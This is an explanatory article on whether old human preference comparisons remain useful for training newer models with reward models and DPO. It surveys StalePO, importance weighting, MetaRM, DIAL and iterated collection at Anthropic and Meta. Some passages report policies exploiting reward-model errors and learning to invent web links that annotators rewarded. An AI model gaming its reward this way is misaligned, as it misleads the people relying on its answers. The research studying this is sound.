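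A retained dataset usually reverses this relationship. If a developer uses HelpSteer3's 2024 answers to train a leading model in 2026, the old answers are unlike the model's own, and most of them are probably worse. The off-policy answers in the experiment with Qwen and Gemma had only the first disadvantage, and they still did worse.

The benefit that lightly trained models get from stronger answers therefore doesn't carry over to most retained datasets. The advantage of stored answers on open-ended tasks might partly carry over. If it comes from the variety of a mixed pool, old answers from many models could still provide it, but if it comes from GPT-4's better writing, a newer model has little to gain.

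The results in favor of on-policy data carry over more easily. The shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues doesn't depend on which model is stronger, because earlier and later versions of the same policy wrote all the answers. As a model improves, its answers win more comparisons against those in any fixed dataset, and Sun and colleagues generally found stored answers less useful in that situation.

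Old answers aren't always weaker, though. Qwen2.5 1.5B is newer than UltraFeedback, but it lost 65% of the comparisons with UltraFeedback's answers and gained more from training on them than on its own. A developer building a small model for phones could also find that a two-year-old dataset from large models is better than anything the small model can write. The choice between old and fresh answers depends on how the old ones compare with what the model writes today. A developer can test this by having people compare a few hundred old preferred answers with the model's new answers to the same prompts.

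Even poor comparisons can help a weak model. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, training on pairs of the two worst UltraFeedback answers still doubled the AlpacaEval win rate, from 12.7% to 25.8%. With prompts from Open Assistant 2, a dataset from 2023, the two worst answers raised the win rate by only 2.5 points, to 15.2%. They also lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 74.3% to 66.5%, while the best preferred answers lowered it only to 72.3%. Weak preferred answers can thus damage a skill the model already has while improving its general style.

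In each of these experiments, a model labeled the answers, usually the same model for old and fresh answers, so none of them compares old human judgments with fresh ones. If human standards have changed since annotators labeled a dataset, training directly on it could be worse than these results suggest.

### Old prompts and old comparisons at Meta

Prompts can be old even when the policy writes new answers. Meta's chat model did better with users when its training prompts were recent. Old prompts can cause some of the same problems as old answers, and Meta's training method may explain why.

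Nie and colleagues kept the earlier messages fixed and trained the model only on its next reply, to avoid simulating whole conversations. A prompt from an earlier version's traffic contains that version's replies, so the current model has to continue a conversation it would have handled differently. Its training is therefore partly off-policy, even though the final reply is new. The team acknowledges this weakness and relies on recent prompts and short development cycles to limit it.

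Before online reinforcement learning, Meta ran DPO on a small set of preference data that included older comparisons from the development of Llama 3.1. It kept these older comparisons to maintain performance on standard benchmarks. The rest of the set included comparisons about safety and image generation.

Nie and colleagues describe DPO as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems, and say it still works for these even though it is off-policy. For example, when the chat model kept answering Hindi speakers in English, the team built fine-tuning and DPO data from these failures and collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model's preference for English. On a set of difficult cases, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

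This was a favorable case for DPO because the desired change was easy to specify and the examples came from the model's own recent mistakes. For the broader goal of making conversations more engaging, the team relied mainly on online training, in which the model wrote new replies and the reward model scored them.

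## What can be recovered from old comparisons without new human labels?

An old preferred answer can be worse overall than the current model's answer and still be better in one respect. To use that advantage, a developer has to teach it to the model without also teaching the rest of the old answer. A developer can also make the reward model more accurate on new answers by giving some old comparisons more weight or by training it partly on unlabeled new answers.

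### Corrections to an older translation system

Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, studied the problem in Amazon's translation services. Translation pipelines like theirs handle millions of short texts every month, so having people correct a fresh batch of translations for every new model would cost too much. The team does have human corrections of translations by older systems. Each correction gives a preference comparison in which the corrected translation is preferred and the original machine translation is rejected.

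The editors fixed mistakes and left the rest alone, so their corrections keep much of the old system's wording. Of 24,220 corrected English-to-Hindi segments, 55% were closer to the old system's translation and 24% to the new model's.

The paper defines stale data in terms of separate qualities, such as accuracy, style and fluency. Let Q_k(x, y) be how good translation y of text x is on quality k, and let y_b be a translation that the current model writes itself. The data is stale for that model if, for a non-negligible share of the comparisons, there is a small set S of qualities such that

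Q_k(x, y⁺) > Q_k(x, y_b) for every k in S, and Q_k(x, y⁺) < Q_k(x, y_b) for every other k

A comparison is stale, then, when the old preferred answer beats the current model's answer on a few qualities and loses on the rest. The same dataset can therefore be stale for a strong model and useful as it is for a weak one. The definition counts qualities without weighting them by importance, so a correction that fixes a serious legal error but is worse in style, fluency and formatting would still count as stale.

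### How StalePO changes the training loss

Two known weaknesses of DPO are that it can promote a poor preferred answer and that it doesn't protect the model's own better one. It also sums the changes in log-probability over a whole answer, even though an editor may have changed only two words. StalePO has one component for each of these three problems.

To avoid imitating the corrections, it replaces the DPO loss with

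σ(r̂(y⁺)) − σ(r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻))

where r̂ is again the reward implied by the policy's probabilities. Suppose training raises r̂ to 1 for the preferred answer and lowers it to −1 for the rejected one. The gap is 2, and this loss is about −0.15. If r̂ falls to −1 and −3 instead, the gap is the same but the loss is about −0.61. DPO's loss would be 0.13 in both cases. StalePO therefore tends to make both old answers less likely, and the rejected one more so, although the formula doesn't guarantee this at every step.

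An anchor protects the model's own translation y_b, which the researchers sampled before training. It adds a penalty of

max(0, log(π₀(y_b|x) / π(y_b|x)))

If training halves the probability of y_b, the penalty is about 0.69. If training doubles it, the penalty is zero, so the anchor never prevents the model's own translation from becoming more likely.

The third component deals with individual tokens. Lowering an answer's total probability doesn't determine where the lost probability goes, and the model could put nearly all of it on a few words. At each position in the old answers, StalePO measures the KL divergence between the starting model's next-token predictions and the current model's. It multiplies the sum of these divergences by a constant and adds the result to the answer's implied reward. Changes at different positions can cancel out in the answer's total probability, but not in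 this sum.

### What the old corrections were worth

The researchers trained the open model GPT-OSS 120B. For Hindi, they first had another model, Kimi K2.5, select corrections that made the wording more conversational, changed passive sentences to active ones or tidied the punctuation. This left about 24,000 comparisons. For Turkish, they used 10,000 comparisons without this filter.

To measure the results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked 5,000 test segments in each language for seven qualities. The main measure was the share of segments that passed all seven checks. For Hindi, the researchers also trained versions with only some of the components:

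| Pushes both old answers down | Anchor | Token-level constraint | Change in segments passing all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (DPO) | No | No | −0.4 points |
| No | No | Yes | +0.5 points |
| No | Yes | No | −0.2 points |
| Yes | No | No | +0.6 points |
| Yes | Yes | No | +7.4 points |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | +14.9 points |

No component helped much alone. With only the downward push, the model moved steadily away from its own good translations as well as the old ones. The anchor and the token-level constraint limit such damage, but on their own they don't replace DPO's preference loss, which still trains the model to favor the correction. Simply training the model to imitate the corrections gained only 1.8 points.

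Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three components are necessary, but in their results the downward push achieved half of the full gain when combined with only the anchor. It achieved almost nothing when combined with only the token-level constraint, which suggests that the anchor matters more. Each result comes from a single training run, so repeated runs could change the size of these gains.

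Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a similar overall gain of 13.8 points. They also agreed with Claude about where the gains were, but not about their size:

| Quality | Claude | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Style | +20.9 points | +15.9 points |
| Fluency | +16.5 points | +37.3 points |
| Accuracy | −5.4 points | −3.5 points |

Most of the new accuracy errors the translators found were minor ones in which the model left words untranslated. The team's style guide asks for conversational Hindi, which often uses an English word in Hindi script instead of a formal equivalent. For example, the trained model wrote "enter" in Hindi script where the human correction had a formal Hindi verb. So the model used more conversational Hindi than some of the editors did, and in places it went too far. A loss that pushes the model away from old answers doesn't limit how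 far it moves.

This also makes the old corrections a misleading test. The model trained to imitate the corrections scored 45.8 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. The untrained model scored 37.4 and StalePO 36.4.

On the unfiltered Turkish data, StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO lost 0.2. Accuracy rose by 1.0 point. No translators checked these results. The Turkish model was already better before training, so the smaller gain doesn't show how much the Hindi filter contributed.

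Amazon allows the team to publish only the changes in pass rates, not the rates themselves, so a gain of 14.9 points could mean going from about 20% to 35% or from about 80% to 95%. Training also used guidance besides the old comparisons. A model decided which Hindi corrections were still useful, and every prompt included the style guide, so training may partly have taught the model to follow instructions it already had. If the current model beats the corrections on every quality, the set S is empty and, as Dhaipule and colleagues acknowledge, StalePO can preserve the model's behavior but not improve it.

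### Giving relevant comparisons more weight

Some comparisons in a retained dataset may also resemble the current policy's answers, even if many don't. Importance weighting gives the similar ones more influence. Ackermann and colleagues use it to correct the mismatch they identified between the reward model that best fits the old pairs and the one that would best fit the new pairs.

They multiply each comparison's Bradley-Terry loss by

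w = (π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x)) / (π₀(y⁺|x) · π₀(y⁻|x))

where π₀ is the policy that wrote the old answers and π is the current one. If the current policy is twice as likely to write each of the two answers, the comparison counts four times. The formula doesn't include human preferences, since it assumes that people would judge the same pair in the same way as before.

In the earlier example of a reward model that uses only length, both answers contained the facts in 40% of the old pairs, and the new policy writes only such pairs. The right weights are therefore 2.5 for these pairs and 0 for the others. Trained with these weights, the reward model learns the best length-only rule for the new answers without new labels.

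In principle, a developer should recompute the weights and retrain the reward model after every policy update. That would be far too slow, so Ackermann and colleagues do it in stages. They train a reward model on the old comparisons and train the policy against it for 100,000 samples. Then they compute new weights, retrain the reward model on the same comparisons, and continue training the policy. At each stage, they also reset the KL penalty so it measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one.

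A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labeled the training pairs and judged the final answers against reference answers. The table shows how often the policy's answers won:

| Task and policy | Reward model never retrained | Retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
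| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Retraining helped in every case, more for summaries than for chat. It added about 19% to the training time of the 1-billion-parameter model. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeler and judge, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. All these policies are small, and the researchers repeated only the first row with several random seeds.

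### Why a few comparisons can dominate

Small differences in token probabilities compound over a whole answer. Suppose the current policy gives each token of an old answer a probability 2% higher than the old policy did. Over 200 tokens, the answer's weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If the other answer in the pair has the same advantage, the comparison's weight is about 2,750. If the token probabilities were 2% lower for both answers, the comparison's weight would be about 0.0003.

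If a dataset has 999 comparisons with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 2,750, the last one has 73% of the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is about 1.9, so the developer's 1,000 comparisons are worth roughly two equally weighted ones. If the annotator made a mistake on the heavily weighted pair, the reward model will mostly learn that mistake.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, point out that the variance of such weights grows exponentially with the length of the answer, which makes plain importance weighting impractical for long ones. Ackermann and colleagues' theory leads to a similar conclusion. With n comparisons, their limit on the reward model's extra loss contains a term proportional to

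W / √n

where W is the largest possible weight. If W rises from 1 to 2,750, keeping this term the same would take about 7.6 million times as many comparisons.

The usual remedy is to make the weights less extreme and accept some bias. Ackermann and colleagues flatten them by raising each one to a small power. The table shows what this does to two pairs of 200-token answers, and the win rates they measured for summaries after retraining the reward model once:

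| Exponent | Both answers 2% likelier per token | Both answers 2% less likely per token | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.27 | 0.78 | 72.2% |
| 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.024 | 0.976 | 70.0% |
| 0.001 | 1.008 | 0.992 | 74.3% |

Without retraining, the win rate in this experiment was 64.4%. The main experiments used an exponent of 0.001, which removes almost all of the correction that the theory calls for. With that exponent, a comparison counts only about 2% more than one whose raw weight is a billion times smaller. The win rates also show no trend as the weights become more equal.

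The weights are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement. In another experiment on summaries, Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reward model and changed only the starting point of the KL penalty, which raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. Each figure comes from one run, and the full method's results varied by two or three points between random seeds. Retraining might also help because the new reward model makes somewhat different mistakes from the one the policy has learned to exploit. A reward model retrained on unweighted comparisons would test this, but the paper's ablations don't include one.

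Capping the weights is an alternative to flattening them. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the same pair weight into DPO's loss and caps it, because extreme values can make the training updates explode. With a cap of 10, for example, the pair with a weight of 2,750 would get a weight of 10. The paper reports less over-optimization than with ordinary DPO, especially when the KL penalty is weak.

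In reinforcement learning on math and code, Shen and colleagues use a formula that gives an answer full weight when the old and current policies are equally likely to write it, and almost none when its raw weight is very large. Training remained stable even when they split each batch of the model's own answers into 64 successive updates. The gap between the old and current policies is usually much larger with a retained dataset. If the difference is 10% per token instead of 2%, the raw weight of a single 200-token answer is about 190 million.

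Importance weighting also requires the probabilities that the old policy gave to its answers. A developer who kept the old model can compute them. But public datasets often combine answers from dozens of models, including proprietary ones whose probabilities outsiders can't compute. Ackermann and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. A simpler weight uses only the current policy's probabilities, which amounts to assuming that the old policy was equally likely to write any answer. In their tests, DPO with this weight did slightly better than ordinary DPO on three of four summarization models and worse on both chat models.

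A developer who has some labels for the new task can learn the weights instead. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) used 6,796 labeled science, math and coding comparisons to reweight 155,577 arena votes. The reweighting lowered the reward model's loss on similar comparisons by 15%.

### Training on new answers that nobody has labeled

Weighting can't help if the dataset has no comparisons involving answers like the new ones. But the policy can generate as many new answers as the developer wants, and two methods use them to adapt the reward model without asking people which ones they prefer.

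Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, noticed that as a policy changes during training, the reward model's scores for its answers move closer together. Their method tries to spread the scores out again. At each step, it temporarily adjusts the reward model's parameters to widen the gaps between the scores of the policy's answers to a prompt. It then computes the ordinary loss on old comparisons with the adjusted parameters and uses the result to update the original ones. In effect, old comparisons count for more when learning from them also separates the scores of the new answers.

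The adjustment depends only on the size of the gap between two answers' scores. If a reward model scores two new answers at 1.0 and 1.1, moving the scores to 0 and 2 widens the gap, and so does moving them to 2 and 0. Only the old comparisons determine which answer ends up with the higher score, and they may not contain the relevant difference between the new answers.

Dou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in several rounds, adapting the reward model to the latest policy before each one. People compared its answers to 100 prompts with those of the model before RLHF. The table shows the percentage of comparisons it won:

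| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 44 | 54 |
| 2 | 63 | 65 | 57 |
| 3 | 72 | 69 | 63 |
| 4 | 68 | 65 | 77 |
| 5 | – | – | 69 |

The same comparisons supported several rounds of improvement, but then the results got worse. With only 100 prompts, the four-point drop could be chance, although GPT-4's judgments peaked in the same rounds. On the dialogue data, the reward was still rising in the fourth round, when the answers had stopped improving. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they need people or GPT-4 to decide when to stop. Their comparison with ordinary RLHF also favors their method, because they first used these evaluations to pick its best round.

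*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces a method called DIAL. A small network, the critic, learns to distinguish the reward model's internal representations of old labeled answers from those of new unlabeled ones. The reward model learns to make the two sets indistinguishable to the critic while still predicting the old preferences. If this works, good new answers have representations close to those of good old ones and receive similar scores.

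Wu and Choudhury tested this during RLHF on 227 prompts that a model should either answer or refuse. Some only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. After every pass of policy training, they adapted the reward model to the policy's latest answers. The policy, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. The test is limited because deciding whether to answer or refuse is much simpler than deciding which of two helpful answers is better.

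The paper's other experiments compare DIAL with training on labels for the new data. With English comparisons and unlabeled Korean, Thai and Chinese answers, DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% and often came close to a reward model trained on labeled translations. But when the old data were short fragments of student essays and the new data were whole essays, DIAL raised the correlation with human scores only from 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.86 when training used labels for the whole essays. DIAL therefore seems most useful when the new answers express familiar content in a different form.

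Unlabeled answers can sometimes rule out a bad explanation of the old labels. In one of Wu and Choudhury's artificial tasks, the reward model had to pick the odd item out of five foods. If the old lists contained four fruits and one other food, picking the food that wasn't a fruit was always right, but this rule failed when the new lists contained mostly sauces. On the new lists, an ordinary reward model chose correctly 31.8% of the time and DIAL 55.9%, compared with 20% for guessing.

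It can also match the wrong things. If the old lists contain fruits and one vegetable, and the new ones contain vegetables and one fruit, the reward model could match fruits with fruits and vegetables with vegetables. It would then keep the rule "anything but fruit" and get every new list wrong, even though the representations matched and its accuracy on old data was perfect.

Wu and Choudhury prove that, if the same true reward function applies to old and new answers, the error on the new ones is at most the error on the old ones plus a term proportional to the distance between the two sets. This bound doesn't rule out the failure with fruit, because it uses the distance between the answers themselves, whereas training reduces the distance between their representations. A network can give two very different answers similar representations.

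### Qualities that no old answer displayed

Suppose two groups of annotators agree on every pair in a set of comparisons from 2024, in which no answer cites a source. A newer model then writes answers with citations. The first group prefers these answers because the citations make claims easy to check, and the second group dislikes them because the citations interrupt the text.

The two groups' old records are identical, and so are the unlabeled new answers. Any method that uses only this data, including all the methods above, will therefore produce the same reward model or policy for both groups. Since the groups want opposite things, the result must be wrong for at least one of them.

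None of the old comparisons was decided by citations, so importance weighting has no relevant comparisons to weight. MetaRM may separate the scores of answers with and without citations, but it doesn't determine which should score higher. DIAL may place an answer with citations near either good or bad old answers. StalePO moves the model away from faults in the old answers, but missing citations were never marked as a fault.

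A reward model may still predict users' preferences correctly, because the language model it is built on was trained on a great deal of text about what people like. The judgment then comes from that earlier training rather than the retained dataset, much as it does when developers have a model label the new answers. The old comparisons can't confirm the prediction, so to learn which group its users belong to, a developer has to show some of them answers with citations and ask what they prefer.

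## Does it pay to keep old comparisons once new ones arrive?

After collecting comparisons of a new model's answers, developers generally keep the old comparisons for training the reward model. The evidence supports this, but it comes from small simulations and from company reports that give few figures. The case for reusing old comparisons in DPO is weaker.

### How repeated collection works

A developer who wants the reward model to keep up with the policy collects comparisons in rounds. In each round, the developer deploys the latest policy, has people compare its answers, and adds the results to the existing comparisons. The developer then trains a new reward model on the enlarged dataset and a new policy against that model. Deploying the new policy starts the next round.

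Ziegler and colleagues had already collected comparisons while a policy was training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic turned this into a cycle of roughly weekly updates for a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters.

They did this because their reward models became unreliable at high scores. In one test, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one of them to train a policy. Both reward models gave the policy's answers similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy was exploiting that reward model's mistakes.

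The researchers blamed a lack of data. Few stored answers were good enough to earn high scores, so the reward model had little to learn from in that range. A policy trained to score highly writes such answers, and comparing them provides the missing data. But reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers less varied, so the team deployed several versions at once to keep some variety in the new data.

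### Anthropic's old and new comparisons

Anthropic collected three sets of comparisons about helpfulness. After training a reward model on all of them, the team measured its accuracy on held-out comparisons from each set:

| Dataset | Source of the answers | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model before RLHF | 44,000 | 74% |
| Filtered | The same model, with a reward model choosing the best of, usually, 16 answers | 52,000 | 70% |
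| Online | RLHF policies updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

This reward model had trained on comparisons from all three sets, including the newest, so its falling accuracy is not clear evidence of aging. Bai and colleagues conclude that better answers are harder to tell apart. Meta's September reward model, by contrast, failed on batches it had not trained on.

Even a perfect reward model would lose accuracy if the two answers in each pair were closer in score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it would agree with annotators 74% of the time if the scores in every pair were 1.05 apart, but only 67% of the time if they were 0.71 apart. Some of the drop may also come from the small size of the online dataset, since the researchers mention that they had few very good answers to learn from.

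To test whether the newer comparisons improved the policy, the team trained one reward model on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on a mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each dataset, so the totals were about the same. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

Replacing two thirds of the old comparisons with newer ones improved the policy without increasing the amount of data. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining base comparisons were useful, because no run used only newer data. The newer labels may also have been better, since the researchers think the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project.

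### What Meta keeps for Llama

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes repeated collection on a much larger scale. Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. It collected comparisons on the latest version of the model before each new round of tuning, because the reward model's accuracy could fall quickly on unfamiliar answers.

Meta kept the earlier batches, but most of the data was recent because the batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. The first seven batches made up 20% of the total, while the last three made up 45%. A developer who collects the same amount each time would have a much larger share of old data.

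The team also had about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, including summaries, forum posts and conversations with Anthropic's models. It used these to get started while collecting its own, then kept them in the mixture because they did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. Touvron and colleagues don't report how much accuracy the public data added.

Meta did see harm from discarding older data in another part of training, where the language model learned to imitate its own best answers, as chosen by the reward model. Version 3 learned only from version 2's answers and became worse at writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best answers from all earlier versions. It says this fixed such problems and considerably improved performance, but it gives no figures. These were single answers rather than comparisons, but a reward model could similarly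 become worse at judging poems if the newest comparisons contain few of them.

For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta ran six rounds of training and collected new comparisons in each. It trained the reward model on all the comparisons available at the time, but for DPO it used mainly the latest batches, with answers from the best models of the previous rounds. For both, it dropped pairs in which the annotator considered the preferred answer only slightly or marginally better.

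### Why a reward model can use older data than DPO

Suppose an annotator once preferred a clumsy but correct explanation to a fluent but wrong one. A reward model can learn from this comparison that correctness matters, and then score a new explanation that is both correct and fluent even higher. DPO instead makes the clumsy explanation more likely relative to the wrong one, and does nothing to keep the better explanation that the current policy would write from becoming less likely.

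Even for a reward model, old comparisons can do harm if the model can't represent the rule people follow. In the earlier example, where the reward model uses only length, the longer answer won 70% of the old pairs but only 40% of the new ones. If the developer combines equal numbers of both, the longer answer wins 55% overall. The reward model then learns a w of about 0.20 and still scores the longer answer higher, which is wrong for most new pairs. It would score the shorter answer higher only if new pairs made up more than two thirds of the data.

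This doesn't happen if the reward model also takes the facts into account. Meta's later reward models seem closer to this, since they learned from new batches of comparisons without losing much accuracy on old ones.

### Collection schedules since 2025

That later work, on social chat models, is also one of the few recent public accounts of a collection schedule. Nie and colleagues report four batches, dated 25, 31 and 41 days apart, so Meta was adding comparisons about once a month instead of once a week.

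The team trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far, but was less willing to reuse the answers that the chat model learned to imitate. For every model update, the team rebuilt this set of answers from recent user conversations, generating several replies to each and using the reward model to select the best.

Recent textbooks also describe RLHF as repeated collection. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers update preference data and reward models continually, so RLHF is an ongoing process rather than a single run. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical version in which the policy answers one new prompt twice per round. The developer adds the resulting comparison to all the earlier ones and fits the reward model again by minimizing

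L(r) − α · J*(r)

L(r) is the ordinary loss on every comparison so far, and J*(r) measures how well the best possible policy would do if r were the true reward. The J*(r) term favors reward models that rate some answers very highly, so the next policy will tend to try answers that the comparisons haven't ruled out. The new labels will then show whether those answers are good.

### A simulation of four rounds

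Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a simulation to test whether a developer should combine comparisons from all rounds or use only the latest. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model and used it to train the policy. In the main comparison, the policy restarted from the same initial model every round.

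They tried three ways of choosing the reward model's training data. By the fourth round, these differed as follows:

| Training data | Total comparisons | From earlier rounds | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | 0 | Lowest |
| Equal sample from every round | 1,000 | 750 | Slightly higher |
| Everything | 4,000 | 3,000 | Highest |

All three did much better than a single round of RLHF. The first-round policy's gold score fell below zero past a KL divergence of about 200, while the fourth-round scores stayed positive. The advantage of using all the comparisons was clearest at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

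Wolf and colleagues attribute that advantage to having four times as much data, which probably explains much of it. Gao and colleagues had also found that more comparisons reduce over-optimization. The two sets of 1,000 are a better test of age because they are the same size. Replacing three quarters of the latest comparisons with older ones did no harm and may have helped slightly, so old comparisons were about as useful as new ones in this setting.

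However, this setting favored old data. The policy restarted from the same initial model in every round, so it began each time by writing answers like those in the first dataset, and the old comparisons stayed relevant to early training. A developer who moves to a better base model doesn't have this advantage, because the new model may never write such answers.

The researchers also tried continuing from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, with an equal sample of comparisons from every round. This gave the worst results. After the policy over-optimized again in the second round, its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though fresh comparisons improved the reward model.

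Most of the methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth with every method. It may persist partly because each new reward model leads to a new policy, whose answers again differ from those in the data. The cycle would settle only if retraining on the new policy's answers left the reward model unchanged. Wolf and colleagues point out that the known conditions for steadily reaching such a point don't generally hold in RLHF, because a small change in the reward model can change the policy a great deal.

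The policy had only 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million, so the exact round at which progress slowed is weak evidence about current models. The larger reward models did better with every method, especially when the researchers averaged the scores of reward models from different rounds. At the larger size, averaging worked almost as well as training on all the comparisons, so a developer who has lost old comparisons but kept the old reward models may still recover some of the comparisons' value.

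The simulation also leaves out the other ways human comparisons age. The gold model's standards never changed, the instructions always came from the same collection, and the oldest comparisons were only three rounds old.

Recent comparisons helped more in an experiment with larger changes in the data. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) trains the policy and the reward model in turn, using model-generated labels. Training the reward model only on first-round comparisons lowered the policy's scores by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.5 points on Arena-Hard, another test of chat models. Training it only on newer comparisons lowered the policy's scores less, but made the reward model itself slightly less accurate. The paper suggests that the first-round data kept the reward model from losing what it had learned earlier.

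### Whether to buy labels early or late

If old comparisons remain useful, a developer has less reason to save the labeling budget for the newest model. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, divided 30,000 prompts among three rounds of DPO in different ways. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used the preference model PairRM to supply the labels. The last two columns show how often the final model's answers beat GPT-4's according to each judge:

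| Prompts per round | PairRM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| 10,000 each time | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |

Spending most of the budget at the end did worst according to both judges. Yang and colleagues suggest that early labels produce a better policy, which then writes better answers to compare in later rounds. The differences are small, and the two judges disagree about whether spending early is better than spending evenly. Still, the results don't support waiting for the final model before buying most of the labels.

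The choice of pairs mattered too. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers to every prompt, and the researchers could label any two of them. They got the best results from pairs to which the policy implicitly gave almost the same reward. The policy improved in all three rounds with these pairs, whereas with randomly chosen pairs it improved for one or two rounds and then got worse.

This makes sense because a label adds most when the current model can't predict it. But the pairs it can't predict may also be the hardest for people to judge. PairRM labels a close pair as easily as an obvious one, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of labeling costs doesn't account for any difference in difficulty for human annotators.

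### Better answers are harder for people to compare

Llama 2's annotators rated how much better their preferred answer was. As the model improved, the share of pairs rated "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply from the early batches to the late ones, and pairs with a significantly better answer became less common. Touvron and colleagues attribute the change to the difficulty of choosing between two equally good answers, though the team had also asked annotators to write harder prompts over time, which may also have contributed.

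Labels on pairs of similar answers are much harder to predict. In Meta's helpfulness data, the reward model matched the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when the annotator had rated one answer "significantly better". This fell to 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for "negligibly better / unsure", which is close to guessing. Annotators also agreed with each other less often when the answers were similar.

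*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern when experts compared systems that write long, researched answers. The experts agreed substantially more when the comparison included one strong, one middling and one weak system than when it included several of similar quality. Agreement can be low even when people judge ordinary conversations. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed only about a quarter of the time. Their average kappa was 0.33, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

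New labels are less informative when annotators often disagree. If 90% of people prefer answer B, a single annotator identifies the majority's choice 90% of the time. If only 60% prefer it, a developer would need the majority vote of about 40 annotators to be equally sure. At Lambert's estimated price of $1 to $10 per comparison, labeling that one pair would cost $40 to $400.

A reward model can learn from many pairs without a reliable label for each one, because random errors tend to average out. Nie and colleagues trained one reward model only on pairs with unanimous labels, and it was right on 70.9% of such pairs. Another, trained on all the pairs with one randomly chosen label for each, was right on 71.0%. For subjective qualities like how engaging a reply is, a developer can therefore buy one label per pair for training and save repeated judgments for testing. The team warns that this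 may not work as well where factual precision matters.

Dropping close pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3, avoids the noisiest labels but may leave the reward model less able to judge such pairs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward models and other model judges matched human ratings less well when answers to open-ended questions were similar in quality. The paper suggests this is because such models usually train on answers that differ more clearly. Old comparisons between weak and strong answers would have the same limitation, and when a new policy's answers are all good, the reward model will often have to judge close pairs.

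### When annotators reward mistakes

Averaging doesn't help when many annotators make the same mistake. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to choose honest answers, but it didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links, even though links are easy to check. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

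The reward model showed a similar preference for confident errors. In one test, it scored a detailed but incorrect account of US presidential elections much higher than an assistant's admission that it couldn't explain them. The account put the number of electors at 270, which is the number needed to win, out of 538. Bai and colleagues had written both answers, so the example may have been too unlike the training data for the reward model to score reliably. The test therefore doesn't prove that crowdworkers' choices taught the reward model to prefer such errors.

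More rounds of collection can make a problem like invented links worse. If annotators reward invented links, the reward model learns to reward them too, and the next policy invents more. Once both answers in a pair contain invented links, even a careful annotator can't show a preference for an answer without them. Old comparisons could help if earlier models made cruder mistakes that people noticed and marked down, but old labels from people who didn't check the links would only reinforce the error. To correct it, the developer has to pay annotators to open the links, and has to include some answers without invented ones.

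## When people stop labeling, what do model-generated labels put in their place?

A developer who can't pay people to check every new answer can have a model compare the answers instead. The model can judge the current policy's answers as soon as they are written, which solves the problem of coverage. But its labels depend on what it has already learned, either from old human comparisons or from the rest of its training, and don't record what people think of the new answers.

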